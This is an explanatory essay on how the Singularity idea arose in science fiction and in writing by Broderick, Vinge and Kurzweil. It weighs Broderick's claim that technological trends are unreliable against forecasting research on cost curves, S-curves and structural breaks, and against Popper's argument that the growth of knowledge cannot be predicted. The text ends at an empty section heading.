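# The Singularity in Science Fiction and Essays, and Why Technological Trends Are Unreliable Guides to the Future

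## The claim that change makes trends unreliable

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point in the future at which technology creates minds that far exceed people at intellectual work, and older ways of picturing the future stop working. The idea developed in science fiction and in speculative essays by scientists. It fits poorly with ordinary technological forecasting, which mostly measures how fast something has changed and assumes it will keep changing that way. The Australian writer Damien Broderick contrasted the two in "Tearing Toward the Spike", a symposium paper of 2000 that appeared online in 2001. "The unreliability of trends is due precisely to relentless, unpredictable change," he wrote, and he saw the Singularity as the metaphor novelists and essayists had used to express this. He called it the Spike, after a curve that climbs until it looks vertical.

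Broderick (1944–2025) was a novelist, anthologist and critic with a doctorate in the semiotics of fiction and science, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Broderick, Damien*. He took the idea of the Singularity from Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American writer of "hard" science fiction, which tries to respect known science. Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000. The Locus obituary *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024) credits him with introducing the concept.

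*Excerpts from The Spike* (Broderick, 2001) includes the same sentence about trends and gives more of the reasoning. Broderick says that trends grow less reliable the farther anyone projects them. He asks how a forecaster could guess what some physicist or engineer will come up with in ten years, let alone forty. He calls extending a curve into the future "nothing but guesswork and faith".

The general claim is that a trend becomes a worse guide the further ahead a forecaster extends it. If true, this applies to shipping tonnage as much as to computers. A more extreme claim is that a Singularity would bring change so fast and strange that no existing trend would continue. A reader can accept the general claim and reject the Singularity altogether. For example, someone who expects computer chips to stop improving next year also believes that trends fail. Anyone can test the general claim against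 old forecasts, but the Singularity has no precedent, so the case for it rests on an argument about what superhuman minds would do.

Broderick describes change as both relentless and unpredictable, but relentless change does not by itself make a trend unreliable. A savings account at a fixed 5 percent changes every year, and its owner can still calculate the balance for 2050 to the penny. Broderick's claim therefore depends on the change being unpredictable. Saying that unpredictable change defeats prediction would be nearly empty without an explanation of where the unpredictability comes from, and Broderick attributes it to invention, in the form of laboratory results that nobody has yet had.

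### The vocabulary of trends

A trend is a regular pattern in past measurements, and extrapolation extends that pattern beyond the last measurement. Suppose a pond has 100 lily pads on June 1 and 200 a week later. These counts fit both a gain of 100 pads a week and a doubling every week. Ten weeks after the first count, the pond would have 1,100 pads under the first pattern and 102,400 under the second.

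A quantity that doubles at regular intervals grows exponentially, which means by a constant percentage per period. The doubling time is one week for these pads and about ten years for a sum that grows at 7 percent a year. An S-curve begins much like an exponential and then flattens as it nears a ceiling. If the pond has room for 10,000 pads, one such curve gives the number after *t* weeks as 10,000 / (1 + 99 × 2^−*t*).

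| Week | 100 more each week | Doubling each week | S-curve with a ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 198 |
| 2 | 300 | 400 | 388 |
| 4 | 500 | 1,600 | 1,391 |
| 6 | 700 | 6,400 | 3,926 |
| 8 | 900 | 25,600 | 7,211 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 102,400 | 9,118 |

The S-curve's ceiling is an asymptote, a line that a curve approaches without reaching. By week 15 the curve is at about 9,970. An asymptote can also be vertical. As *x* shrinks toward zero, 1/*x* passes every finite number, going from 10 when *x* is 0.1 to 1,000 when *x* is 0.001. On a graph against time, a vertical asymptote is a date at which the formula gives infinity. Exponential growth has no such date, however steep it becomes.

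Moore's law is the engineer Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. Popular writers often stretch it to cover computing power in general, and Broderick casually gives the interval as a year, eighteen months or two years. The choice matters because, over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the quantity by 1,024, every eighteen months by about 100, and every two years by 32.

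### Where the dates come from

In "Tearing Toward the Spike", Broderick warns that Moore's law is a record of the past, not a reliable guide to the future, yet he expects a Spike by 2030 or 2050. He had used those dates before. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the 1997 edition of his book, which puts the upheaval "around 2050, or maybe even 2030". Such dates come largely from trends. Vinge (1993) acknowledges this in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, where he bases his own range of 2005 to 2030 "largely on this trend", meaning the steady improvement of computer hardware. Broderick considers it hard to predict ten years ahead and much harder to predict forty, so by his own standard a date thirty or fifty years away is guesswork.

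In the book he himself wonders whether the exponential curves are "bogus", since the points on them come from separate inventions by separate people and could as easily have zigzagged. He answers only that an exponential is the next curve to try after a straight line. He then rates ideas on a joking "bogosity" scale, from zero for quantum theory to ten for a flat Earth, and gives the supposed curve of scientific progress toward the Singularity a five.

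Broderick's next piece of evidence, the size of the largest known prime number, supports his warning better than it supports the trend. The record stood at 79 digits in 1951 and 378,632 digits in September 1996, and by June 1999 it had passed two million. Broderick concludes that Moore's law is holding up "impressively well", but the number of digits doubled about every 3.7 years from 1951 to 1996 and about every fourteen months from then to 1999. He attributes the faster growth to the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, a project in which volunteers pooled their computers over the internet. In 1997, a prime of one million digits had been estimated to be up to a decade away. The new way of organizing the work changed the process behind the curve, which forecasters call a structural break, and in this case the change happened to speed up growth.

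Broderick also quotes the systems expert Dan Clemmensen, who argued that nobody should believe a date for the Singularity offered a decade in advance, because technology advances exponentially or faster and most of the necessary change will come in the final year. Broderick found this persuasive, though he thought Clemmensen's own deadline of 2006 preposterous, and he called his own project "both quixotic and impossible". The argument is weaker than Broderick thought. If a quantity doubles every year, half of its growth falls in the last year; if it doubles every two years, the share is 29 percent. Rapid growth can also be predictable. In *The Six Epochs*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) tells of a lake owner who goes on vacation when lily pads cover less than 1 percent of the water, and returns a few weeks and seven doublings later to find the lake covered and the fish dead. If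 the owner had known the doubling time, they could have calculated the date before leaving. A change in the doubling time or an unknown ceiling would have made that calculation wrong.

The best argument that Broderick can both distrust trends and keep the dates comes from a lecture he reports, which Vinge gave in San Diego in February 1995. Vinge granted that every technology runs into limits, but said that a thriving field is usually "a superposition of saturating curves", in which one technology takes over as another flattens, so the combined curve keeps rising. On this view, the trend in computing as a whole deserves more trust than the trend in any one kind of chip. That is reasonable, but the combined curve keeps rising only if the next technology arrives on time, and its arrival is the sort of event that Broderick says nobody can foresee.

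Vinge wrote that if engineers could not automate the growing complexity of chip design, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s and the runaway would never come. It therefore seems fairest to read 2030 and 2050 as dates for a Spike if the curves hold, and as no more certain than the curves themselves. Broderick comes closer to saying this elsewhere in the essay, when he sets out a tree of possible futures instead of a single path.

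### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

Writers had been linking accelerating change with a break in history for four decades before Broderick's essay.

- 1958: The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled a conversation about technology that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history.
- 1965: The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".
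- 1970: The American journalist Alvin Toffler, in *Future Shock*, described the distress of people whose society changes faster than they can adapt.
- 1983: Vinge, in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*, compared the arrival of superhuman intelligence to the center of a black hole.
- 1993: Vinge set out the argument in full at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored.
- 1997: Broderick published the first edition of *The Spike*.
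- 2005: Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, in which he put the event at around 2045, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed* reported.

In 1958, Ulam wrote a memoir of his friend John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, who had died the year before. He wrote that one of their conversations "centered on" the ever accelerating progress of technology and on changes in the way people live, but he did not quote von Neumann, date the conversation, or indicate who said what. Vinge correctly calls the sentence a paraphrase. Kurzweil prints it as von Neumann's own statement and takes it to mean that human progress is exponential, although Ulam mentions only acceleration and no particular law of growth.

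Both men were mathematicians, and in mathematics the phrase has an exact meaning. An essential singularity is a point near which a function comes as close as one likes to every possible value, so it approaches no limit there. It is impossible to tell whether von Neumann meant anything so precise, but another remark in the memoir hints that he may have. Ulam says that von Neumann's deep knowledge of history shaped his view of the future through "a sort of analytic continuation". Mathematicians use analytic continuation to extend a function beyond the region where they first defined it, and a singularity can block it. Von Neumann was thus extrapolating from history, and according to Ulam, most of his guesses about the political events leading to the Second World War, and about its military course, were "amazingly correct". After the war, he thought another calamity was extremely likely almost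 at once, but it did not come.

Toffler wrote about how people cope with accelerating change. He coined "future shock" in a 1965 magazine article (Kirkus Reviews, 1970) and defined it as "the dizzying disorientation brought on by the premature arrival of the future". He modeled the term on culture shock, the confusion of a traveler in a country where yes may mean no and familiar cues no longer help. Travelers can go home, but people whose own society has changed have no old culture to return to. This argument has little bearing on forecasting, because Toffler thought that people could describe the new society, study it and prepare for it. He and Broderick agree on the narrower point that habits formed at one pace of change mislead people at another.

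Toffler supported his sense of a turning point with the economist Kenneth Boulding's observation that, for many statistical series about human activity, the date that divides history into two equal halves lies within living memory. But when a quantity has long grown exponentially, about half of its running total always falls within the latest doubling time. If a country's coal output has long doubled every forty years, about half of all the coal it had mined by 1870 was mined in the preceding forty years, and the same is true for 1970. Boulding's observation is therefore good evidence of long, steady growth, but it gives no reason to expect a break.

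### Three meanings of one word

By 2005 writers were using "the Singularity" for at least three things:

- growth to infinity, in which a formula fitted to past data has a vertical asymptote at some date, as in the physicist Heinz von Foerster's equation for world population;
- runaway intelligence, in which machines or enhanced people design still better minds, faster each time;
- a limit to foresight, a date beyond which people at present can say nothing useful.

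The Singularity can mean a limit to foresight, the arrival of superhuman minds, or both. The remark in Ulam's memoir concerns a limit to human affairs as people know them and doesn't mention superhuman minds. Vinge distinguished his view from von Neumann's for that reason, since for him "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity" and the inability to foresee the future was a consequence of it. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he explained that the future would be in some sense unknowable because the creative impetus would no longer come from people. Kurzweil takes the word from mathematics but says plainly that his growth rates stay finite. He also describes life after the event in some detail, which would be impossible if there were a strict limit to foresight.

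Broderick's sentence about trends concerns the limit to foresight, while his dates depend on the runaway and on the hardware that is supposed to start it. The difference matters when checking a forecast. If machines outthink people by 2030 but the economy keeps growing at 3 percent a year, a forecaster who promised "the Singularity" for that year would be right in one sense of the word and wrong in another.

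## Extrapolating a trend, and how the error grows with distance

Broderick called extending a curve into the future guesswork, but forecasters can measure how wrong such guesses tend to be. One way is hindcasting, in which a forecaster might take an old series of prices, hide everything after 1970, extend the curve from there and compare the result with the actual prices. Repeating this for many products and starting years shows how far off an extrapolation usually is after five or twenty years.

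Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for 53 technologies. They begin with three energy sources whose prices have behaved very differently. Over 150 years, the price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three, with no long-term trend. Nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times more expensive. Solar modules, the panels that turn sunlight into electricity, cost about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 and 82 cents in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Farmer and Lafond use a simple model to estimate the probability that solar prices will turn around and start rising, as nuclear prices did.

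### A random walk with drift

The model uses the logarithm of the cost, because when a cost falls by a constant percentage each year, its logarithm falls by a constant amount. Each year the logarithm changes by an average step plus a random shock:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Here *y*(*t*) is the logarithm of the cost in year *t*, *μ* is the average step, or drift, and *n*(*t*) is the shock. The shocks average zero, and their typical size is the standard deviation *σ*. For solar modules *μ* is −0.10 and *σ* is 0.15, so the cost falls by about 10 percent in an average year, but a rise of 5 percent is not unusual.

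Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Each step starts where the last one ended, so a shock changes the price permanently. Earlier studies mostly fitted a straight line to the logarithms of prices and treated every departure from it as temporary. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecast better on average, especially over short periods.

To forecast *τ* years ahead, the forecaster averages the last *m* steps to estimate *μ*, and adds that average *τ* times to the latest value. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

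- **Future shocks.** The price will receive *τ* new shocks. The variance of a sum of independent shocks is the sum of their variances, so these add *τσ*² to the variance of the forecast error.
- **A wrong slope.** The *m* past steps contained shocks too, so their average misses the true *μ* by an amount with variance *σ*²/*m*. The forecaster then repeats the same mistake *τ* times, which multiplies its variance by *τ*² and adds *τ*²*σ*²/*m*.

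Past and future shocks are independent, so the total is

variance of the forecast error = *σ*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The typical error is the square root of this. The table gives the error for a forecaster with 20 past steps. The last column converts it into a multiple of the price, using the *σ* of solar modules.

| Years ahead (*τ*) | Future shocks (*τ*) | Wrong slope (*τ*²/20) | Typical error | For solar, wrong by a factor of |
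|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.0*σ* | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 2.5*σ* | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 3.9*σ* | 1.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 6.3*σ* | 2.6 |
| 40 | 40 | 80 | 11.0*σ* | 5.2 |

At five years, most of the error comes from future shocks, which more past data cannot remove. Shocks and the error in the estimated slope contribute equally when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record goes back, here 20 years. Beyond that, the slope error contributes more, and the total error grows almost in proportion to the distance.

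Broderick was therefore right that a trend becomes less reliable the farther anyone projects it, but a long forecast can still indicate the direction of change. Over forty years, the drift alone would cut the price of solar modules about 55-fold, and a typical error in either direction gives a range from an 11-fold fall to a 280-fold one. The future price is very uncertain, but it is lower than today's throughout that range. The direction also becomes more certain with distance, since the expected fall is 1.3 times the typical error at five years and 2.4 times at forty. All of this assumes that the drift stays the same.

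### How the formula did on old prices

Farmer and Lafond took most of their data from a collection at the Santa Fe Institute, a research center. It covered 66 technologies, and they kept the 53 whose costs had fallen so steadily that chance was probably not the cause. Many of these are industrial chemicals, and others include transistors, hard drives and Japanese beer. They based each forecast on only six years of prices so that even short records could yield many tests. In total, they made 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead.

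The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond explain the gap by autocorrelation, the tendency of good years to follow good years and bad years to follow bad ones. They added a parameter for this, and with a value of 0.63 the formula matched the errors at nearly every distance. However, they chose 0.63 because it gave that match. Averaging the estimates from individual technologies gave only 0.25, a value their tests rejected. The agreement on the overall size of the errors is therefore partly a result of how they chose the parameter. The agreement on how the errors grow over twenty years is better evidence, because a single parameter could easily have failed to fit all twenty distances.

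Longer records also gave better forecasts, up to the 16 steps that Farmer and Lafond tried in their main comparison. If drifts changed often, old prices would make forecasts worse and short records would do better. But the choice of technologies favors the method. Farmer and Lafond used the whole of each record to decide which technologies were improving, and left out 13, including nuclear power and crude oil. A forecaster at the time could not have known which to leave out.

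Farmer and Lafond use "Moore's law" for any cost that falls by a roughly constant percentage a year. Computer hardware has some of the strongest such trends in the data. The cost of a transistor fell by an average of 39 percent a year over 38 years, with a *σ* of 0.24. With 20 past steps, a forecaster would expect a 148-fold fall over ten years, with a typical error of a factor of 2.5. The trend is so much larger than the noise that people understandably came to rely on it. Memory chips improved almost as fast, at 36 percent a year, but with more noise (*σ* = 0.38). In general, the faster a technology improved, the more its progress varied from year to year.

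Farmer and Lafond used 33 past steps to forecast that solar module prices would keep falling by about 10 percent a year until 2030. They estimated a chance of about 5 percent that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Their central forecast for 2023 works out to 30 cents a watt in 2013 dollars. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives a typical 2023 cost of 26 cents a watt in 2020 dollars, a little below the forecast and well within its margin of error. It also reports that this method's forecasts of renewable costs have typically stayed within their 95 percent ranges.

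Other forecasting methods have often done worse than extrapolating trends. According to Farmer and Lafond, expert forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Baumgärtner and Farmer say that, in the past, the large simulations behind many climate reports substantially overestimated what renewable energy would cost.

### Wright's law

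A calendar does not make anything cheaper, so many researchers prefer to link cost to experience. In 1936 T. P. Wright published a study of the cost of airplanes, and the rule named after him holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Cumulative production is everything that manufacturers have made so far. As an equation,

log(cost) = constant + *ω* × log(cumulative production)

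*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates *ω* at −0.38 for solar modules, which means each doubling of production cuts their cost by 23 percent. The cut is about 45 percent for transistors and only 5 percent for Danish wind turbines.

Lafond and colleagues tested Wright's law on 51 products, nearly all from the earlier study. They gave it a large advantage by assuming that the forecaster already knew how much manufacturers would produce, but it still did only slightly better than Moore's law. The two laws perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially, and adding it up over the years smooths out most of the variation. The logarithm of cumulative production therefore rises at a nearly constant rate. For solar modules, it rose by 0.318 a year. Multiplying that by the Wright's law exponent of −0.38 gives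 −0.12, the same yearly change in the logarithm of price as in the price record.

The choice between the two laws matters to a government deciding whether to subsidize a new technology. If production causes costs to fall, buying more solar panels makes later ones cheaper. But lower prices also increase sales, so causation can run the other way. And some technologies have improved quickly before anyone produced them in quantity, which supports the simple time trend.

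Whether cost depends on time or on production also matters for distant forecasts, because production cannot grow exponentially forever. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that, at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth must slow before then. Solar electricity would cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if cost depends on time, and $12 to $15 in plausible scenarios if it depends on production. Baumgärtner and Farmer consider it an open question which law forecasts better.

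A trend can also hide a change that is already under way. The cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4 percent a year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation, have not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, even if both component trends continue unchanged. Someone who extrapolated only the total cost would miss this. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of machines that split water to make hydrogen, similarly warns that the parts of new technologies may become cheaper for different reasons and at different speeds.

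*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this research at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. Most of the tests described here come from that group and use overlapping data, so they do not independently confirm one another.

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Cost can fall for a long time, but the number of people who own a product has a limit. The early part of an S-curve looks so much like an exponential that both may fit the data. Suppose someone counts the lily pads on a pond once a week for four weeks and gets 100, 198, 388 and 748. The table shows three curves fitted to those counts.

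| Week | Count | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 10,000 | S-curve, ceiling 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 101 | 100 | 101 |
| 1 | 198 | 197 | 198 | 197 |
| 2 | 388 | 385 | 388 | 385 |
| 3 | 748 | 753 | 748 | 753 |
| 10 | not yet known | 82,500 | 9,118 | 45,700 |

All three curves come within 1 percent of every count, but by week 10 the highest forecast is nine times the lowest. The S-curve with the lower ceiling fits best only because these counts were taken from that curve without any error. If the observer miscounted by even 1 percent, the fit would give no good reason to choose among the three curves.

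The equation for the S-curve shows why. The quantity *y* grows at a rate of *ky*(1 − *y*/*L*), where *k* is the initial growth rate and *L* is the ceiling. When *y* is 1 percent of *L*, the term in brackets is 0.99, so growth is only 1 percent slower than in an exponential. The ceiling has almost no effect on the data until *y* gets much closer to it. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) demonstrates this with models of spheroids, which are small balls of growing cells. Early measurements showed only that the maximum size was larger than any size yet observed.

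*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) warns that fitting an S-curve anyway gives "spurious certainty", because the computer will return a ceiling whether or not the data contain information about one. The first buyers of a new product may also be unlike everyone else. If enthusiasts buy for reasons that other people do not share, their purchases do not show how many others will follow.

S-curves fitted to early growth also tend to err in one direction, by putting the ceiling too low. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, generated 10,000 artificial S-curves with a known ceiling, added noise, and fitted new curves to the early part of each. When growth had reached 5 percent of the true ceiling, the median estimate was only about 40 percent of that ceiling. The bias lasted until 30 to 40 percent of the curve was visible. A more common fitting method also usually put the ceiling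 too low, but its estimates were so scattered that the middle half ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to 20 times it. Someone who distrusts an exponential and draws an S-curve through the same points is therefore likely to predict the slowdown too early.

Knowing how other technologies grew can help forecast a new one. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) studied 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their S-curves have remarkably similar shapes. Central forecasts based on these similarities and each technology's early data were typically within a factor of two, even when they started at 5 percent of the eventual ceiling and looked decades ahead. This is the best recent evidence that S-curves can be useful early on. But all 120 technologies completed their growth, and a forecaster in the middle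 of a boom does not know whether the current technology will, or whether it has reached 5 percent of its ceiling or 50. For solar power in 2050, the method gives a 90 percent range of 18 to 290 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, a 16-fold difference.

An older forecast shows the danger of leaving out the ceiling. In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond extended the growth of solar energy, which had averaged 42.5 percent a year for three decades, and found that solar would supply 20 percent of the world's energy by 2027. They presented this as a rough calculation without error estimates. Wagenvoort puts solar capacity in 2024 at 1,852 gigawatts. At the 10 to 25 percent of full output that Baumgärtner and Farmer consider typical, that capacity would produce 2 to 5 percent of the useful energy the world consumes. Output would have to at least quadruple in three years to reach 20 percent. The paper's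 forecast of solar prices has held up well, so a reliable cost trend does not guarantee a reliable production trend.

### Noise and structural breaks

The formula for the forecast error covers random shocks and errors in estimating the drift, but not a structural break, in which the drift itself changes. If the drift changes by *δ*, the break adds *δ* to the error in the forecast logarithm each year. More past data does not reduce this error, because all of it comes from before the change. If solar prices stopped falling today, a 20-year forecast from the old trend would be too low by a factor of about seven.

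A break in a trend can speed up growth, as it did for the largest known prime number once volunteers pooled their computers. It can also reverse the trend. Farmer and Lafond note that the cost of building coal power plants fell for much of the twentieth century, then began to rise around 1980. They add that a forecast of nuclear production made in 1980 would have been far too optimistic.

It can take years to tell a break in a trend from ordinary noise. If the shocks are independent, the average of *n* yearly steps has a typical error of *σ*/√*n*. For solar modules, this error takes nine years to fall to half the drift of 0.10. So if the trend stopped today, it might take until 2035 to be reasonably sure that it was not just a run of bad years. Autocorrelation would make the wait longer. For transistors, whose drift was much larger than the noise, one year would be enough.

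Progress that comes in jumps can look like a series of breaks in the trend. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) examined 1.74 million records of electronic components and tracked the best performance on sale each year. For 29 capabilities, such as the speed of memory chips, they counted a year as a substantial advance if the best performance rose by more than about 26 percent. Of the episodes of substantial advance, 78 percent lasted only one year. This is good evidence against a smooth climb but not against a random walk, because 78 percent of episodes would also last a single year if advances came purely by chance in 22 percent of years. M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to predict advances in 204 capabilities, and found that data on manufacturers and the range of products for sale did not improve predictions based on past advances.

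Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that their data contain several clear breaks. Their measured errors include the effects of these breaks, which may partly explain why the errors were larger than the plain formula predicts. They conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless, and their results support this for costs over ten or twenty years. The forecasts also did not require guessing what a physicist or engineer would invent, which Broderick thought impossible and the philosopher Karl Popper argued was impossible in principle. Similarly, a life insurer can estimate how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones.

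This reasoning works only if the future resembles the tested cases, and the tests don't extend nearly as far ahead as the dates that interested Broderick. Farmer and Lafond stop their main comparison at 20 years because few of the records are long enough to go further. Of the 53 technologies, only milk production in the United States has a record long enough to test a 40-year forecast.

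## Inventions that cannot be foreseen

Broderick distrusted trends because nobody can guess what a researcher will find in ten years' time, and he treated this as obvious. The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) tried to prove it. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that no method can predict the growth of knowledge, and that nobody can therefore predict the course of history. He was attacking historicism, his name for theories that claim to foretell human development from laws or trends in the past, and Marxism was his main target. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, goes through the argument in Popper's five steps:

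1. The growth of knowledge has a strong influence on history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore historicism fails, since it aims at such a theory.

Steps 4 and 5 concern theories like Marx's, but the first three apply to any long forecast, including one that extends a curve. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, the English economist who warned in 1798 that population would outrun the food supply. He reasoned from the farming of his day and could not have known what people would later learn about raising yields and limiting births.

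### Describing the wheel before anyone has made one

Popper thought step 2 was convincing on its face, because people cannot know today what they will only learn tomorrow. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives an example he credits to Popper. Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realizes that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it by describing it.

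MacIntyre applies this only to inventions that consist mainly of a radically new concept, such as the wheel, where describing the invention is most of inventing it. Many other inventions are easier to describe than to build, and people had a clear idea of television long before anyone could make a set. According to a study guide to the book *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, MacIntyre also holds that an innovation can be explained afterwards even if it could not have been predicted. This matters for trends because a smooth curve through past inventions can make each of them look expected.

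Popper admitted that his short argument was not a logical proof, and published a formal one in *The Open Universe* (1982). Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his summary that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict "its own future results". Suppose a computer will reach a new result a year from now. To state that result today, it would have to finish the same calculation today, so the result would no longer be a future one. A faster computer could reach the result sooner, but it would then be the one that made the discovery. Popper therefore applied the argument to whole societies of scientists and machines.

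The biologist John Maynard Smith reviewed *The Open Universe* in the *London Review of Books* and accepted that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. But forecasters rarely need certainty. The 2030 census count will be new knowledge, yet demographers at the US Census Bureau can already estimate it to within a few percent.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that step 2 is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then nobody knows it now. But the definition does not show that any such knowledge will turn up, or that it will matter. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will miss some exam questions because nobody can know the right answer to a question whose answer they don't know. This objection defeats the claim of a strict proof, but the article accepts a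 weaker version of step 2, that people in the past failed to anticipate an enormous amount of later knowledge and the same will probably be true of people today.

Some evidence suggests that inventions can be foreseen. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) points out that at least three people besides Alexander Graham Bell and his rival Elisha Gray had built working telephones years earlier. He quotes a historian of electricity who wrote in 1901 that every important electrical invention had been claimed by more than one person. If several people reach the same invention independently, the knowledge of the time must have made it possible, and a well-informed observer might have foreseen it. But this supports foresight over years, not generations, because the inventions possible forty years from now depend on those made in between.

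The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) dealt with the difficulty by giving up prediction. In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), he speculated about artificial worlds, machine intelligence and the redesign of living things. He later said he had written about what could happen, not what would. He compared the book to a climbing guide to the Alps, whose author does not claim that every climber must reach every peak, according to Lem.pl's *Summa technologiae*. Lem looked for possibilities by comparing technology with biological evolution, on the principle that engineers might one day match whatever nature has already done. This method can identify possible achievements but cannot predict when anyone will reach them.

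Lem also imagined automating discovery. The New Inquiry's *The Art of Conjecturing* describes his idea of "information farming", a controlled process that would yield new discoveries. MacIntyre's argument would still apply, because a farm that produced a new theory would have discovered it, not predicted it. But discoveries might then arrive at a steadier rate, and a forecaster can extrapolate a rate without knowing what the discoveries will be.

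### How much of history depends on invention

In the passage that Naimisha Forest quotes, Popper says his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. That extent varies greatly. Everyone who will be 40 in 2060 is already alive, so demographers know roughly the maximum number of 40-year-olds that year. But their jobs will depend heavily on inventions that nobody has made yet.

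A forecast can add to knowledge and change what happens. McDonough argues that Marx undermined his own prediction by publishing it, because capitalists could read about the weaknesses of capitalism and correct them. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. From the 1990s, chip makers published joint timetables based on Moore's law, which gave each company reason to keep up with a schedule it expected its competitors to meet. Some of the trend's regularity may therefore come from people's belief in it.

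Popper also distinguished between laws and trends in a way that bears directly on Broderick's sentence. A law of physics holds everywhere and always, whereas a trend describes one place and period and lasts only as long as the conditions that sustain it. Popper's example was population growth, which might continue for centuries and then change within a decade. Anyone who relies on a trend is therefore relying on those conditions to continue, and usually nobody knows what all of them are.

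### Forecasting a capability without the device

The main reply to Popper and Broderick is that a forecaster may not need to know what anyone will invent. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, used about 18,000 vacuum tubes, which were bulky glass devices that often burned out. Two years later, physicists at Bell Labs made the first working transistor, a small piece of solid material that could do the same job as a tube, and by the late 1950s manufacturers were selling computers built from transistors. Few people in 1945 could have described such a device, but someone could have correctly predicted that a dollar would buy more computation each year without mentioning transistors.

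A capability can be easier to predict than any particular device because many groups pursue it at once. As Broderick notes, companies under commercial pressure to produce faster chips fund research in many directions, so one of them should find the next improvement, provided that one exists and is within their reach. If five independent projects each have a 30 percent chance of producing a successor in time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. A forecaster could then be fairly confident of a successor while having little idea which one it would be.

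The five projects have to be independent. If they all depend on the same physical effect or the same source of money, they may all fail together, and the chance of a successor falls back toward 30 percent. The reply works best when, as in computing, buyers do not care what is inside the machine, there are several candidate technologies, and physical limits are still far away. It also works best when someone has already measured the capability for a long time. Even computing did not meet this last condition in 1945, because there were very few computers to plot. The long curves from mechanical calculators through tubes to chips were drawn after the transistor was invented, so they do not show that anyone could have made the forecast in 1945.

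The reply fails when no successor arrives. The economist John Kay observes that crossing the Atlantic took days by ocean liner in 1939, about six hours by jet in 1969, and still about six hours in 1999. Concorde flew the route in about half the time, but airlines retired it in 2003 without replacing it. The trend toward faster travel and the demand for it were real, but buyers would not pay for the next aircraft.

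Extrapolation also fails when an invention creates a quantity that nobody was measuring. Before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, nobody could have plotted the cost of a picture of the bones inside a living hand. A forecaster in 1967 could not have extended the falling cost of reading a human genome, because practical methods for reading DNA came a decade later. MacIntyre's argument applies in full here, because the forecaster would need the concept of what the graph measures before drawing it.

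A correct forecast of a capability may still reveal little about its effects. *Lack of imagination can stifle progress* reports the view of Nathan Rosenberg, an economist of technology at Stanford, that people who saw the telephone, the laser and the computer arrive often misjudged their uses. If people cannot foresee the uses of an invention they have seen, they cannot infer them from a price curve drawn decades earlier. This seriously limits the reply, because Popper's argument concerned the course of history, which depends on what people do with cheap computation as well as on its price.

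### Clarke's two failures

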